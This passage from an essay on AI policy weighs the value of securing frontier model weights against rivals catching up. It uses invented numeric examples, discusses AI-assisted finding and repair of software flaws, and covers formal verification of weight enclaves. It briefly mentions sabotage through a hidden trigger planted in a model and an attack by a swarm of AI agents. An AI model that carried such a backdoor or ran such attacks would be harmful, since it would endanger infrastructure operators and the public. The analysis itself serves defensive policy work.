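Lohn estimates that Chinese developers trail by only about half a year. *America is still beating China in the AI race*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, argues that American companies still have better models and more computing power. But it describes two strong Chinese releases, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. On CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming software flaws, the open-source GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent, against 83.8 per cent for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. The post says that this is only one measure of hacking ability and that Mythos is still comfortably ahead overall.

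Rivals can catch up without breaking in. DeepSeek competed with leading American models while using roughly a tenth of the computing power, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute partly to new methods, including distillation. Engineers take ideas with them when they change jobs, and some companies have sued over files that former employees allegedly took. Other developers may also have the same ideas independently. If a rival would have an equally good model in six months anyway, preventing theft delays the rival by at most six months.

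Those months would be worth far more if the model could speed up AI research. In this invented example, the leader starts the year six months ahead, with a new model that triples its research speed. A rival works at today's speed until it has an equally good model, which it either steals from the leader on the first day or builds itself after six months. The model then triples the rival's speed too, or raises it by only half if the rival is short of chips. The table gives the leader's advantage at the end of the year, in months of progress at today's speed.

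| | Rival has as many chips | Rival has few chips |
|---|---|---|
| Rival steals the model | 0 months | 18 months |
| Rival builds its own | 18 months | 27 months |

For example, suppose the leader starts six months ahead and makes 36 months of progress during the year, which puts it at 42. A rival with plenty of chips that builds its own model makes 6 months of progress in the first half of the year and 18 in the second, so it ends the year 18 months behind. If the model did not speed up research, the leader would lose only its original six-month lead in a theft.

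In this example, limiting the rival's chips protects the lead as much as preventing the theft does, and doing both protects it most. But chip limits can't replace security, because a government with few chips can give them all to its most important project and has more reason to steal methods that get better results from each chip.

Strict security would also slow the leader down. The next table uses the same example, with the generous assumption that strict security always prevents the theft. It shows how likely theft would have to be without strict security for the leader to keep a larger lead by accepting the slowdown.

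| How much security slows research | Rival has as many chips | Rival has few chips |
|---|---|---|
| By a tenth | 20 per cent | 40 per cent |
| By a third | 67 per cent | Never worthwhile |

A small slowdown is easy to justify if the rival has plenty of chips and theft is fairly likely. A slowdown of a third is justified only if theft is very likely, and if the rival has few chips, the slowdown would hurt the leader more than the theft would. The measures that slow research least should therefore come first, such as limiting outbound data from the machines that hold the weights. Housing staff on site and banning them from working in two top compartments need a much stronger justification.

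How a lead is used matters as well as its size. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends extending the American lead partly to gain time for managing AI's risks. A company well ahead of its rivals can stop to test a dangerous model, but a theft could take away that time without the company knowing. People who think AI is developing too fast may also welcome the slowdown from strict security, provided that rivals don't overtake the companies that accept it.

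If the main danger is misuse, the value of preventing theft depends on what defenders can do before a similar model becomes freely available. If the model is good at hacking, a delay of a few months gives software makers time to repair the flaws it can find. The same delay is less useful if the model could help someone make a biological weapon, because vaccines and detection systems usually take longer to prepare. Protecting the weights would gain more time if other developers also chose not to release models with the same abilities.

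Protecting models from sabotage matters just as much when rivals are moving fast. A hidden trigger in a model that runs power stations or writes military software would do the same harm even if a Chinese company had released an equally good model the week before.

### Cheaper attacks and cheaper repairs

Spy services have long relied on software flaws that the maker doesn't know about. One flaw can cost between $10,000 and $2.5 million, according to figures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. They also cite a 2017 RAND study, which found that flaws were publicly disclosed almost seven years, on average, after an attacker discovered them. A service could therefore collect flaws and use them for years.

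AI makes such flaws easier to find. According to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations*, the hacking abilities of AI models double about every five months, which would mean a fivefold increase in a year. Criminal groups and smaller states can download the AI model GLM-5.3, so some may soon have skills that are listed only for stronger attackers in RAND's 2024 classes. A swarm of AI agents has already attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

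Defenders can use the same models to find the flaws first. If they repaired most flaws within months, a top intelligence service would lose much of its collection of flaws, which is one of its main advantages over weaker attackers. AI companies can also test their own code with a new model before anyone else can use it, but they would lose this head start if a spy stole the model during training.

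The evidence from 2026 that AI models can find software flaws is stronger than the evidence that they can repair them. CyberGym tests whether a model can find a flaw and confirm it, but a defender also has to write a repair, check that it breaks nothing else and install it everywhere. Nevo warned in his essay for IFP that attackers can adopt new tools immediately, while defenders often need tests and approvals first. Research teams may be especially slow, since they often care more about keeping their software working than about updating it quickly.

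The June executive order told the US Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure within 30 days. According to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and decide which to repair first. It could shorten the time between finding a flaw and repairing it, but a leak of its list of unrepaired flaws would help any spy.

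AI may help defenders most by speeding up formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software meets its specification. AI now regularly makes breakthroughs in mathematics, so these proofs should take much less work than the five-year effort on the seL4 microkernel. RAND's ISL5 calls for verified software, which looked close to impractical when people had to write every proof.

This would work best on a small system, such as a weight enclave that runs only essential programs. In another invented example, a company's ordinary network has 200 serious flaws and its enclave has 20. An attacker has a 20 per cent chance of finding each flaw that remains after repairs, and needs only one.

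| | Defender repairs 95 per cent of flaws | Defender repairs 99 per cent of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 87 per cent chance of a break-in | 33 per cent |
| Enclave | 18 per cent | 4 per cent |

Very good AI tools would make the enclave hard to enter through software, because defenders can come much closer to checking all of an isolated, simplified system. The same tools would still leave the large network exposed, so AI makes isolating and simplifying a system more worthwhile.

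As software became harder to break, intelligence services would have more reason to bribe employees or tamper with chips. A larger share of the security budget would then have to go on vetting staff, guarding buildings and inspecting hardware. AI could help spot unusual behaviour among staff, but people would still have to build shielded rooms and interview job applicants' former neighbours. The software part of SL5 may become much cheaper within a few years, but the parts that restrict people's lives or take years to build will probably stay expensive.
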